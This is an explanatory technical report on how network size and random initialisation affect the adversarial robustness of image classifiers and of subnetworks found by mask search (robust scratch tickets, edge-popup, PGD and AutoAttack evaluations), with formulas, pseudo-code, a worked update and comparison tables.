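# How overparameterisation and random initialisation affect the adversarial robustness of neural networks and their subnetworks

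## Robustness, model size and random weights: the background

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep answering correctly when someone has altered its inputs to cause mistakes. In image classification, the alteration is usually a change to the pixel values that a person would not notice. A neural network that does well on ordinary photographs typically misclassifies almost all of the altered ones. The usual defence is adversarial training, which fits the network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) on altered images generated during training. It helps, but it is slow and works best with large networks.

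A network can be robust without having its weights trained. In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) set the roughly 11 million weights of ResNet18, an image classifier, to random values and kept them fixed. They trained only a mask, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight, in which a zero removes the weight from the network. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a subnetwork with 20% of the weights correctly classified about 79.3% of ordinary test images and about 48.1% of adversarially altered ones. The full ResNet18, after adversarial training, scored 81.73% and 50.19%. Fu and colleagues call such subnetworks robust scratch tickets (RSTs).

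These subnetworks are described as untrained because their weights keep their random initial values, but the search for a mask is a form of learning from data. It took 160 passes through the training images, with fresh perturbations computed along the way. Surprisingly, all of the learning can go into choosing which connections to keep. How well this works depends on the size of the random network and on how its weights were drawn.

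### Weights, layers and channels

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In a fully connected layer, every output unit $v$ computes a weighted sum of the values $Z_u$ coming from the units $u$ of the layer before,

$$I_v = \sum_u w_{uv} Z_u ,$$

and then applies a simple non-linear function, most often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The multipliers $w_{uv}$ are the weights. Setting one of them to zero cuts the connection from $u$ to $v$, and a mask does nothing more than this. The last layer has one output per class, and the class with the largest output is the network's answer.

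Image classifiers consist mostly of convolutional layers, which organise their values into grids called channels, with one value for each position in the image. A colour photograph has three channels (red, green and blue), and later layers have tens or hundreds. A kernel is a small grid of weights, typically 3 by 3, that slides across one input channel and contributes to one output channel. Every pair of input and output channels has its own kernel, so a layer with 64 input channels and 128 output channels has 8,192 kernels, or 73,728 weights if the kernels are 3 by 3.

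A network's depth is its number of layers, and its width is the number of channels in each layer, or units if the layer is fully connected. The number of weights in a layer is proportional to the product of its input and output widths, so doubling the width of the whole network roughly quadruples its weights, while doubling the depth only about doubles them.

### Perturbations and how to measure robustness

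Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the standard definition. If a classifier correctly assigns an image $x$ to class $c$, an adversarial example is another valid image $z$ that it assigns to a different class and whose distance from $x$ is at most the perturbation limit $\varepsilon$. The difference $\delta = z - x$ is the adversarial perturbation. Most of this literature measures distance with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255, which many papers shorten to "$\varepsilon = 8$", lets each value change by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the range.

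A change of eight steps is small for one pixel, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and an attacker may change all of them at once. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) attributed networks' vulnerability to such changes to their being too nearly linear. In a weighted sum, moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which can be large when there are thousands of inputs. The attack built on this idea, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss, a number measuring how wrong the output is. One such step changed the label that GoogLeNet, a well-known classifier of the time, gave to a photograph.

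Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with several small ones:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta_t} L)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $L$ is the loss, and clipping limits the change in each pixel to at most $\varepsilon$. The attack usually starts from a random point within this limit. The number in a name such as PGD-20 is the number of steps. Fu and colleagues used PGD-7 to search for masks on CIFAR-10 and PGD-20 for most of their tests.

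Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack at a given $\varepsilon$. This is an upper bound on its accuracy against the strongest possible attack at that $\varepsilon$, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. The bound can be loose. Croce and Hein found that PGD sometimes fails because of its fixed step size, or because the gradient of the usual loss vanishes when the network's outputs are very large. They therefore combined four attacks into AutoAttack: two improved versions of PGD, FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases the robust accuracy was lower than the published figure. For 13 models it was lower by more than 10%.

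Under AutoAttack, a stricter test, the adversarially trained ResNet18 of Fu and colleagues drops to 46.39% and the 20% subnetwork to 42.55%, which widens the gap from about two points to nearly four. The 5% subnetwork of the same ResNet18 does better, at 45.75%. In the larger WideResNet32, a subnetwork with 5% of the weights scores 48.90%, against 49.66% for the adversarially trained dense network (the full network from which the subnetwork comes). The subnetworks therefore still come close to adversarial training under AutoAttack, though some come closer than others.

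### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote attack and defence as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $(x, y)$ is an image and its correct label drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the perturbation that makes the loss on the image as large as possible. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses weights that make this worst-case loss small on average. If the worst-case loss were close to zero on every image, no allowed perturbation could fool the network.

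Each training step runs PGD on a batch of images to approximate the inner maximum, then adjusts the weights as though the perturbed images were ordinary training data. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this adjustment moves the outer objective in the right direction, but only for smooth functions and exact inner maxima. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network attacked with PGD. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on their experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily. Training is slower because every step needs several gradient calculations; Fu and colleagues cite a slowdown of between three and thirty times.

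Adversarial training also lowers natural accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% natural accuracy and 45.8% under PGD-20, while the same architecture trained on unmodified images reached 95.2% natural accuracy. Defences have improved considerably since then. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists 98 defended CIFAR-10 models whose robust accuracy under AutoAttack averages 53.44%, and the most robust of them combines 93.6% natural with 75.28% robust accuracy. The scratch tickets of 2021 fall far below these figures, but they are of interest for how they compare with a conventionally defended network of the same design and period.

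Mądry and colleagues also found that network size affects robustness. Small networks that could learn the unmodified images well predicted one fixed class for every image when trained against PGD. The researchers attribute this to the much more complicated boundary that a robust classifier may need. An ordinary classifier has to put each image on the correct side of the boundary, whereas a robust one has to put a whole box of side $2\varepsilon$ around each image on the correct side.

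The search for a robust scratch ticket keeps the inner problem and changes the outer one. With $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication and $f$ for the network's output, it reads

$$\min_{m}\; \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(m\odot\theta,\, x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)\quad\text{with } m\in\{0,1\}^N,\ \|m\|_0\le k .$$

The random weights $\theta$ are now constants, and the minimisation is over masks $m$ that keep at most $k$ of the $N$ weights. The remaining ratio is $k/N$, and the pruning rate is $1 - k/N$.

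### Datasets and architectures

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images in 100 classes. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet100 is a 100-class subset of it.

Perturbation limits vary with the dataset. In *Robust Binary Models by Pruning Randomly-initialized Networks*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) allow perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on CIFAR-100 and 2/255 on ImageNet100. Robust accuracies from different datasets are therefore not comparable, even when the attack is the same.

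ResNets are convolutional networks in which each block of layers adds its output to its own input, which makes deep networks much easier to train. The number in a name such as ResNet-34 is the number of layers. WideResNets have the same design but more channels per layer, and the second number in WideResNet-34-10 is the widening factor. Liu and colleagues point out that their ResNet-34 is not the WideResNet-34-10 common in work on robustness, which has almost twice as many weights. The savings Fu and colleagues report suggest that their WideResNet32 has roughly 45 million weights, about four times as many as their ResNet18.

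### Three meanings of overparameterisation

An overparameterised network has more weights than it needs, but researchers measure the excess against different baselines. For example, *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment without adversarial attacks that found a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights in a Wide ResNet-50 with 69 million random weights. The subnetwork classified 73.3% of ImageNet test images correctly, the same as a fully trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights.

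That Wide ResNet-50 has about 54 weights per training image, and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 has more than 220. Theorists who study trained networks usually define overparameterisation by this ratio, and they try to explain why a model that could memorise its training data should still work on new images. Enlarging the dataset lowers the ratio without changing the network.

Overparameterisation can be measured against a target network that already performs the task. By this measure, the Wide ResNet-50 is about 3.2 times the size of the ResNet-34 it has to imitate. The existence theorems for subnetworks use the same measure. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) summarises one theorem, under which pruning can turn a random network into a close approximation of any ReLU network of width $n$ and depth $l$, provided that the random network is twice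 as deep and wider by a factor that grows like $\log(nl)$. A harder task needs a larger target, so the same network is less overparameterised for it. Ramanujan and colleagues note that networks of practical size are less overparameterised for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10, and their ImageNet subnetworks did not match the same network with trained weights.

The ratio of the original network's size to that of the subnetwork finally kept is 69 to 20.6, or about 3.3. This is the inverse of the remaining ratio, so pruning harder raises it. It is close to the ratio for the target network here only because the subnetwork and the ResNet-34 happen to be of similar size. If 5% of the weights were kept instead of 30%, the ratio for the subnetwork would rise to 20, while the other two ratios would stay the same. Fu and colleagues describe subnetworks at a remaining ratio of 5% as severely underparameterised,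 although they consider the networks these come from overparameterised. The two descriptions are consistent, but a claim that "overparameterisation helps robustness" means little until it is clear which of these ratios changed.

### What random initialisation fixes

Before training, every weight in the network is drawn at random. The choices to make include the shape of the distribution, which can be normal, uniform or limited to two values, and its scale, which usually depends on the layer. The widely used Kaiming normal initialisation draws weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt{2/n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to each unit. This scale keeps signals from vanishing or exploding as they pass through the layers. For a unit with 512 inputs, the standard deviation is 1/16.

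The signed Kaiming constant, which Ramanujan and colleagues introduced for mask searches and Fu and colleagues adopted, gives every weight in a layer the same magnitude and a random sign. Each weight in the example would be either +1/16 or −1/16, with only the sign chosen at random. The seed of the random number generator determines which values are drawn. Two seeds produce networks with the same statistics but different individual weights, so there is no reason to expect a mask fitted to one to suit the other. Fu and colleagues report averages over three seeds.

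In ordinary training, these choices set a starting point, and gradient descent can then move any weight to any value. A mask search can delete a weight with the wrong sign but cannot correct it, so the initial draw must contain every value the finished subnetwork will use.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis and its strong version

The word "ticket" comes from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018). Suppose a dense network with random initial weights $\theta_0$ reaches test accuracy $a$ after $j$ training steps. Frankle and Carbin predict that a mask $m$ exists that keeps far fewer weights and whose subnetwork, trained alone from $m \odot \theta_0$, reaches at least accuracy $a$ in at most $j$ steps. To find such a "winning ticket", they trained the dense network, removed the weights of smallest magnitude, reset the remaining weights to their values in $\theta_0$, and usually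 repeated these steps several times.

The reset was essential. In a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, winning tickets kept the accuracy of the original network until only 2.9% of the weights remained. When Frankle and Carbin kept the same masks but drew new initial weights, accuracy began to fall when 21.1% of the weights remained. The result therefore depended on the combination of connections and starting values.

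Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured a strong version of the lottery ticket hypothesis, in which a sufficiently overparameterised random network contains a subnetwork that is already accurate with every weight at its initial value. They built on work by Zhou and colleagues, who had reached 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by learning masks for random networks. In current usage, for instance in *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026), weak lottery tickets are subnetworks that still need training, and strong ones do not. Christopherson and colleagues regard the existence of strong tickets as proved and finding them as the difficulty. A robust scratch ticket is a strong ticket that also withstands attack, and Liu and colleagues found such tickets even in networks whose weights were all either +1 or −1.

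Statements of the strong hypothesis differ in what the subnetwork has to match. Ramanujan and colleagues compare it with a trained network that has the same number of weights. *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (Schönberger, Zorn et al., 2025) compares it with the trained version of the whole original network, which is generally a harder standard because that network is larger. Under PGD-20, the subnetwork with 20% of ResNet18's weights falls about two points short of the trained full network. Much of the evidence that robust scratch tickets equal or beat adversarial training uses the easier standard, comparing a sparse subnetwork of a large random network with a smaller trained network.

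## Searching a random network for a robust subnetwork

At a remaining ratio of 20%, the number of possible masks for a layer of 73,728 weights has about 16,000 digits, so trying them all is impossible. Gradient descent cannot adjust a mask directly, because each entry must be either zero or one. Fu and colleagues instead gave every weight a second number, called its score, adjusted the scores by gradient descent, and kept the weights with the highest scores. Their method is an adversarial version of edge-popup, which Ramanujan and colleagues devised for ordinary image classification.

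### The procedure

The search starts from two sets of random numbers. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed from then on. The scores $s$, one for each weight, affect the network only through their ranking. Within each layer, the top $k$% of weights by score get a 1 in the mask and the others a 0. Using the same percentage in every layer is the simplest rule, though not always the best one when few weights remain. The search still minimises the masked network's worst-case loss, but it does so by adjusting the scores. In pseudo-code, with $\alpha$ for the step size of the attack and $\eta$ for the learning rate of the scores, the CIFAR version is:

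```
draw weights θ at random; never change them
draw scores s at random
for each of 160 epochs, for each batch (x, y):
    m ← 1 for the top k% of |s| in each layer, 0 for the rest
    δ ← random values between −ε and ε
    repeat 7 times:
        δ ← clip_ε( δ + α · sign( ∇_δ L(f(m⊙θ, x+δ), y) ) )
    g ← ∇_m L(f(m⊙θ, x+δ), y), averaged over the batch
    s ← s − η · g ⊙ sign(s)
return the mask given by the final scores
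```

The ranking uses absolute values, as in the code of Ramanujan and colleagues, so a score of −0.3 outranks one of 0.2. This is why the update includes the factor sign(s), which equals 1 when the score is positive. In a small test without attacks, Christopherson and colleagues measured 73.9% accuracy when ranking by absolute scores and 72.6% when ranking by signed ones.

The difficult step is getting from the loss to the scores. By the chain rule, the gradient for a score is the gradient for its mask entry times the rate at which the mask entry changes with the score. The gradient for the mask entry is easy to calculate. In a fully connected layer with a mask, unit $v$ receives $I_v = \sum_u m_{uv} w_{uv} Z_u$, so

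$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{uv}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\, w_{uv} Z_u .$$

This is how fast the loss would change if one could turn the connection up or down gradually. The rate at which the mask entry changes with the score is useless, however. It is zero almost everywhere, because a small change in one score usually leaves the ranking as it was. Straight-through estimation simply replaces this rate with 1. For positive scores, the update becomes

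$$s_{uv} \leftarrow s_{uv} - \eta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\, w_{uv} Z_u .$$

A weight's score therefore rises when the weight pushes the unit's input in the direction that lowers the loss. The formula also applies to weights outside the mask, since $w_{uv}$ and $Z_u$ exist whether or not their product enters the sum. A removed weight's score can thus rise enough for the weight to "pop up" again, which gives edge-popup its name. In a convolutional layer, every entry of every kernel has its own score, and the update sums the contributions from all positions in the image.

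The approximation does not weaken the attack, because the mask stays fixed while PGD runs, so the gradients with respect to the pixels are the true gradients of the current subnetwork, as Liu and colleagues also note. The PGD step in their pseudo-code adds the raw gradient instead of its sign. This is probably a mistake, because a raw gradient multiplied by a step of 2/255 would hardly change the image.

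### One update by hand

A single unit with four inputs, two of which the mask keeps, is enough to show a swap. The inputs are pixel values between 0 and 1, and the perturbation limit is 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255, to make the arithmetic easier to follow. The correct answer is the positive class, and the loss is $L = \ln(1+e^{-I})$, which falls as the unit's total $I$ rises. Because the unit is linear, a single step of size 0.1 from the original image is enough to find the worst perturbation.

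| Weight | Value | Input | Perturbed input | Score before | Change | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.300 (kept) | +0.012 | 0.312 (kept) |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.250 (kept) | −0.007 | 0.243 |
| 3 | +0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.240 | +0.019 | 0.259 (kept) |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.100 | −0.010 | 0.090 |

The mask first keeps weights 1 and 2, which gives $I = 0.30 - 0.10 = 0.20$ on the original image. The attack lowers input 1 and raises input 2. It does not change inputs 3 and 4, whose gradients are zero because they have no connection to the unit. $I$ falls to 0.10, where the derivative of the loss is $-1/(1+e^{0.10}) = -0.475$. With a learning rate of 0.1, every score then changes by 0.0475 times its weight times its perturbed input.

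Weight 3 gains the most because it is positive and has the largest input. It overtakes weight 2, whose negative value was pulling the total down. With weights 1 and 3 in the mask, the same perturbed image gives a total of 0.65, and the loss drops from 0.644 to 0.420, while all four weights keep their original values.

However, the perturbation in this example was computed for the old mask. It left input 3 unchanged because changing that input would not have raised the old subnetwork's loss, but the new subnetwork uses input 3. A fresh attack lowers that input to 0.7 and raises the loss to 0.437, still well below its initial value. The search has to recompute its perturbations at every step because each swap changes which pixels are worth attacking.

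### What the search costs

Learning the mask takes nearly as much computation as adversarial training, even though the weights stay untrained. With PGD-7, each batch needs seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the scores, compared with one in ordinary training. The 160 epochs (passes through the training images) that Fu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 therefore took about as much computation as 1,280 epochs of ordinary training. On ImageNet, which has some 25 times as many images and much larger ones, they used a one-step attack for 100 epochs, equivalent to about 200 ordinary epochs. Liu and colleagues used a ten-step attack for 400 epochs on CIFAR, equivalent to about 4,400 ordinary epochs. *Peek-a-Boo* (2022), a paper on finding better subnetworks in random networks, describes even the original edge-popup, which computes no attack, as computationally demanding.

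A mask search computes a gradient for every weight's score, including the scores of removed weights. Liu and colleagues point out that this takes the same amount of computation at every pruning rate. Compared with training the weights, the search must also sort the scores and do one extra multiplication per weight to carry the gradient through the weight's fixed value. The multiplication is unnecessary when every weight is +1 or −1. Pruning reduces memory use and the number of operations once the search is over, although Liu and colleagues note that scattered zeros speed up a network only on hardware and software designed to exploit them.

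Besides the mask, some statistics in these networks' batch normalisation layers come from the data. These layers shift and rescale each channel to a standard mean and spread. Ramanujan and colleagues, and later Liu and colleagues, froze the parameters that training would normally adjust in these layers, but the layers still estimate each channel's mean and variance from the training images. Although these estimates are few compared with the millions of mask entries, they mean that the network's contents are not entirely random.

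A mask can presumably overfit, just as trained weights can. Liu and colleagues set aside 2% of the training images to choose the best mask from the run, because adversarial training is known to overfit badly.

### Which attack to use during the search

Seven of the eight gradient computations go into the attack, so the obvious way to save time is to use an attack that needs fewer. FGSM needs only one, but it takes a full-size step from the original image, so it produces only corners of the box of allowed perturbations. A mask found this way could be robust at these corners but nowhere else in the box. FGSM with random start takes its step from a random point in the box, which adds almost no computation and gives the search more varied perturbations.

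Liu and colleagues used ATTA, which saves each image's perturbation and starts from it in the next epoch. The attack still takes one step per epoch, but the steps accumulate over the search. The researchers compared ATTA with PGD-10, whose ten steps of $\varepsilon/4$ are enough to cross the whole box of allowed perturbations. Both searches kept 1% of the weights in networks whose weights were +1 or −1, and the researchers measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

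| Dataset and network | Robust accuracy, PGD-10 search | Robust accuracy, one-step search |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 39.65% | 30.86% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 45.06% | 40.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 42.72% | 37.93% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 34.83% | 34.45% |

On CIFAR-10, the one-step search gives robust accuracy four to nine points lower than the PGD-10 search, with the largest gap in the smallest network. It also gives higher natural accuracy. For example, the ResNet-34 subnetwork classifies 81.63% of unmodified images correctly after the one-step search and 76.59% after the PGD-10 search. Training on weaker perturbations usually has this effect. By the same count as before, the one-step search takes less than a fifth as much computation.

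The loss almost disappears on CIFAR-100, perhaps because the perturbation limit there is 4/255 instead of 8/255, and a single step approximates the worst perturbation better when the limit is smaller. If so, one-step searches should also do little harm at the 2/255 limit that Liu and colleagues use on ImageNet100. They used the one-step attack for every method on that dataset because PGD required too much compute, so there is no PGD result for comparison.

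The search can also use a weaker attack than the final test. Running AutoAttack on every batch would be far too slow, so Liu and colleagues used it only to measure the robustness of the finished subnetworks.

### Edge-popup and its forerunners

The first algorithm for finding accurate subnetworks in random networks, published by Zhou and colleagues in 2019, trained a probability for each weight and included the weight with that probability on every pass. Ramanujan and colleagues suspected that this randomness limited the method's performance, because in a large network the algorithm will almost never draw the same subnetwork twice, even if the probabilities stop changing, which makes its gradients noisy. When they ran it as a baseline, they doubled the learning rate until the results got worse and ended up with a rate of 200, compared with 0.1 for their own algorithm, edge-popup.

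Edge-popup replaced the random draw with a fixed rule that keeps the top $k$% of connections by score. Some of the same researchers had earlier trained sparse networks with a similar rule, which ranked connections by the size of their weights. That approach cannot work with fixed weights, because the ranking would never change. Edge-popup learns a separate score for each connection, so it can learn which connections to keep without changing their weights.

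Ramanujan and colleagues also proved that swaps help, at least under idealised conditions. Suppose that the connection from unit $i$ replaces the one from unit $j$ at unit $v$. The score of $i$ was lower before the update and higher after it, so it must have gained more:

$$-\eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v} w_{iv} Z_i \;>\; -\eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v} w_{jv} Z_j , \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\big(w_{iv} Z_i - w_{jv} Z_j\big) < 0 .$$

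The bracket is exactly the change in $I_v$ caused by the swap. Multiplying it by the derivative gives a negative first approximation of the change in the loss. In the worked example, the predicted fall in the loss is 0.261 and the actual fall is 0.224. The proof extends to any number of simultaneous swaps in one layer.

The result holds only for the batch that produced the update, with the rest of the network unchanged, whereas a real update can swap connections in every layer at once. It also needs the swap to change $I_v$ only slightly. A smaller learning rate does not ensure this, because each weight enters or leaves whole, so swaps become rarer but not smaller. The approximation is better in wide layers, where one weight contributes little to the total. In the adversarial version, the perturbation was also computed for the old mask. In the worked example, the fresh attack took back only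 0.017 of the 0.224, but no theorem limits this share in general. The evidence that the adversarial search works is therefore experimental, as it is for adversarial training with PGD.

Choosing connections by their effect on robustness predates robust scratch tickets. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) observed that earlier attempts to make networks both robust and small used pruning rules from ordinary training, which worked poorly with robust training. They instead used the robust training objective to decide which connections to prune. HYDRA still trains the dense network before pruning and fine-tunes the remaining weights afterwards. Fu and colleagues dropped both stages.

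### Newer ways of searching for a mask

Two methods from 2026 change how the search selects what to keep. Both papers report only natural accuracy, so it is unknown how useful the methods are for finding robust subnetworks.

Christopherson and colleagues developed double-scoring because edge-popup needs a percentage set for each layer. Their test network had three hidden layers of 256 units and classified FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. When they varied the percentages, the accuracy of the subnetworks found by edge-popup ranged from 18.6% to 84.4%. Part of this range comes from differences in subnetwork size, but it is still wide for a setting chosen by guesswork.

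Their solution adds a second set of scores. A layer with $d$ weights gets $d$ extra scores that belong to no weight. The algorithm ranks all $2d$ scores together, selects the top half, and discards any extras among them. If 70% of the selected scores are extras, the layer keeps 30% of its weights. Any mask remains possible, because a mask with $r$ ones corresponds to selecting $r$ real scores and $d - r$ extras. The extra scores do not affect the output, so they receive no gradient. They act as a threshold that the real scores must exceed, and the number that exceed it can differ between layers. To obtain sparser subnetworks, Christopherson and colleagues select less than half of the scores, using one percentage for the whole network.

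The headline comparison overstates double-scoring's advantage over edge-popup because the subnetworks differ in size. With a requested pruning rate of 90%, double-scoring reached 82.7% accuracy and edge-popup 77.7%, but double-scoring had removed only 81.3% of the weights. When the researchers requested 95%, double-scoring removed 90.0% and reached 78.0%, which is 0.3 points better than edge-popup at the same size. This difference is smaller than the variation between random seeds. When they pruned a double-scored subnetwork further after the search, to exactly 90%, it reached 70.2%, compared with 73.9% for edge-popup in the same experiment.

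The gain in reliability is more convincing. Double-scoring's accuracy had a standard deviation of less than 0.2 points across seeds, whereas edge-popup's was 19.6 points across the different percentages. Christopherson and colleagues present the advantage as avoiding a fragile search over percentages, not as beating every edge-popup setting. An adversarial version would only need to change the ranking step of the pseudo-code above. Double-scoring might be more useful in the adversarial setting, since Liu and colleagues argue that adversarial inputs make edge-popup less stable in layers that keep few weights.

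*Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* does away with both the ranking and the straight-through estimate. It multiplies each fixed weight by a gate

$$z = \min\{1, \max\{0,\ \mu + \xi\}\},$$

where $\mu$ is a learned number and $\xi$ is fresh random noise with standard deviation 0.5. Unlike a mask entry, a gate can take values between 0 and 1, so the loss has a genuine gradient with respect to $\mu$ whenever the gate is in that range. The noise also gives closed gates a chance to reopen. A gate with $\mu = -0.5$, for example, still opens in about 16% of draws. To make the subnetwork sparse, the method adds a penalty to the loss, $\lambda$ times the expected number of open gates. After training it drops the noise and keeps every weight with $\mu > 0$.

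The number of weights kept thus depends on $\lambda$, which has to be found by trial, whereas edge-popup lets the user set that number directly. The method also brings back the randomness that Ramanujan and colleagues had removed, though in a form that allows exact gradients for each draw. It introduces a new source of error, because a weight can count for half its value during the search but counts fully or not at all in the finished subnetwork.

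On CIFAR-10, the gates found a subnetwork of a Wide ResNet-50 with 88% accuracy after removing 90.5% of the weights. The paper compares this with edge-popup at 88% accuracy and 50% removed, and concludes that the gates nearly double the sparsity at the same accuracy. It credits the edge-popup figure to Ramanujan and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 experiments used much smaller convolutional networks. Liu and colleagues ran the search of Fu and colleagues on a ResNet-34 without an attack, which makes it ordinary edge-popup, and reached 88.43% on CIFAR-10 with 99% of the weights removed. This shows that edge-popup can remove far more than 50% of the weights at similar accuracy, but not that it is the better method, because the networks and training times differ.

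The gates extend mask searches to vision transformers, a newer family of image classifiers. In a random Swin-T network, for instance, the search found a subnetwork with half the weights that reached 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.26% for the fully trained network. The paper also calls its method robust, but here the word means that the search still succeeds when the random network is only a fifth of its original size, not that the subnetwork resists adversarial attacks.

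## Choosing the size of the random network for the task

A mask search takes about as much compute as adversarially training the whole random network, so a larger network is worth searching only if it contains noticeably better subnetworks. That should depend on the task, since a network that is far larger than necessary for CIFAR-10 may be barely large enough for ImageNet. Researchers have searched larger networks for the same task and given the same network harder tasks. Both kinds of experiment suggest that size helps, although most also change other things.

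### Larger networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues compared a subnetwork containing 10% of the weights of a random WideResNet32 with an adversarially trained ResNet18. The subnetwork was more accurate by 1.14 percentage points under PGD-20 and by 1.72 points on unmodified images, with 60% fewer weights (about 4.5 million against 11.2 million). This result is much stronger than the strong lottery ticket conjecture, under which the subnetwork only has to match a trained network of equal size.

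Under AutoAttack, however, the order reverses. The same subnetwork scores 43.91% and the trained ResNet18 46.39%. A sparser subnetwork of WideResNet32 does much better:

| Network | Weights kept | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet32, random, 5% kept | about 2.2 million | 48.90% |
| WideResNet32, random, 10% kept | about 4.5 million | 43.91% |
| ResNet18, random, 5% kept | about 0.6 million | 45.75% |
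| ResNet18, random, 20% kept | about 2.2 million | 42.55% |
| ResNet18, adversarially trained | 11.2 million | 46.39% |

The random WideResNet32 with 5% of its weights beats the trained ResNet18 by 2.5 points while using a fifth as many weights. The original claim therefore holds under the stricter attack, but at a different remaining ratio.

Keeping 20% of ResNet18 or 5% of WideResNet32 leaves about 2.2 million weights, and the subnetwork from WideResNet32, the larger network, is 6.4 points more robust under AutoAttack. This probably exaggerates the benefit of size, because 20% is a poor ratio for ResNet18, whose 5% subnetwork scores 3.2 points higher with a quarter of the weights. If both networks keep 5%, WideResNet32 leads by 3.2 points, but its subnetwork has four times as many weights. A badly chosen ratio can still cancel the benefit of a larger network, since keeping 10% of WideResNet32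 instead of 5% lowers its robustness by five points.

ImageNet is a much harder task. The subnetworks of Fu and colleagues keep far more weights there, and the perturbation limit is 2/255:

| Network | Weights kept | Approximate share of the network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, adversarially trained | 11.17 million | 100% | 37.09% |
| ResNet50, random | 9.41 million | 40% | 35.24% |
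| ResNet101, random | 10.62 million | 25% | 40.65% |

The ResNet50 subnetwork scores 1.9 points lower than the trained ResNet18, and the ResNet101 subnetwork scores 3.6 points higher than the ResNet18 with 5% fewer weights. The two subnetworks differ in size by only 13%, which seems too little to explain the 5.4-point gap between them. The larger random network is more likely the cause, but ResNet101 is also twice as deep as ResNet50, and its subnetwork keeps a smaller share of the weights.

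Ramanujan and colleagues kept 30% of each random network's weights in their ImageNet experiments, which involved no attack. The subnetwork of ResNet101 was more accurate than that of ResNet50 (72.3% against 68.6%), but it was also larger (13 million weights against 7.6 million). Widening the network without deepening it narrowed the gap in accuracy between the subnetwork and the fully trained network, from 7.5 points for ResNet50 to 4.8 for Wide ResNet-50. In *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025), subnetworks of random transformers also improve as the hidden dimension, a measure of width, grows. The transformers were not attacked either, so none of these results shows that robust accuracy would improve by as much.

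### The same network on harder tasks

Liu and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and changed the dataset. They searched random ResNet-34s for subnetworks with 1% of the weights, about 213,000 of 21.3 million, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet100. They used two search methods. The method of Fu and colleagues produces RSTs and keeps the same share of weights in every layer. Liu and colleagues' own method produces what this report calls binary subnetworks. It uses weights of +1 or −1, keeps a larger share in small layers and adds a normalisation step before the output.

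Dividing each robust accuracy by that of the adversarially trained full ResNet-34 on the same dataset makes the datasets easier to compare. On CIFAR-10, for example, the RST scores 34.95% under AutoAttack and the trained network scores 43.26%, so the RST reaches 81% of the trained network's robust accuracy. The lower rows of the table give the same ratio for natural accuracy, with networks trained or masks found on unmodified images.

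| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation limit | 8/255 | 4/255 | 2/255 |
| RST, under AutoAttack | 81% | 60% | 33% |
| Binary subnetwork, under AutoAttack | 104% | 95% | 61% |
| RST, no attack | 93% | 74% | 63% |
| Binary subnetwork, no attack | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| Small trained network, no attack | 97% | 86% | 72% |

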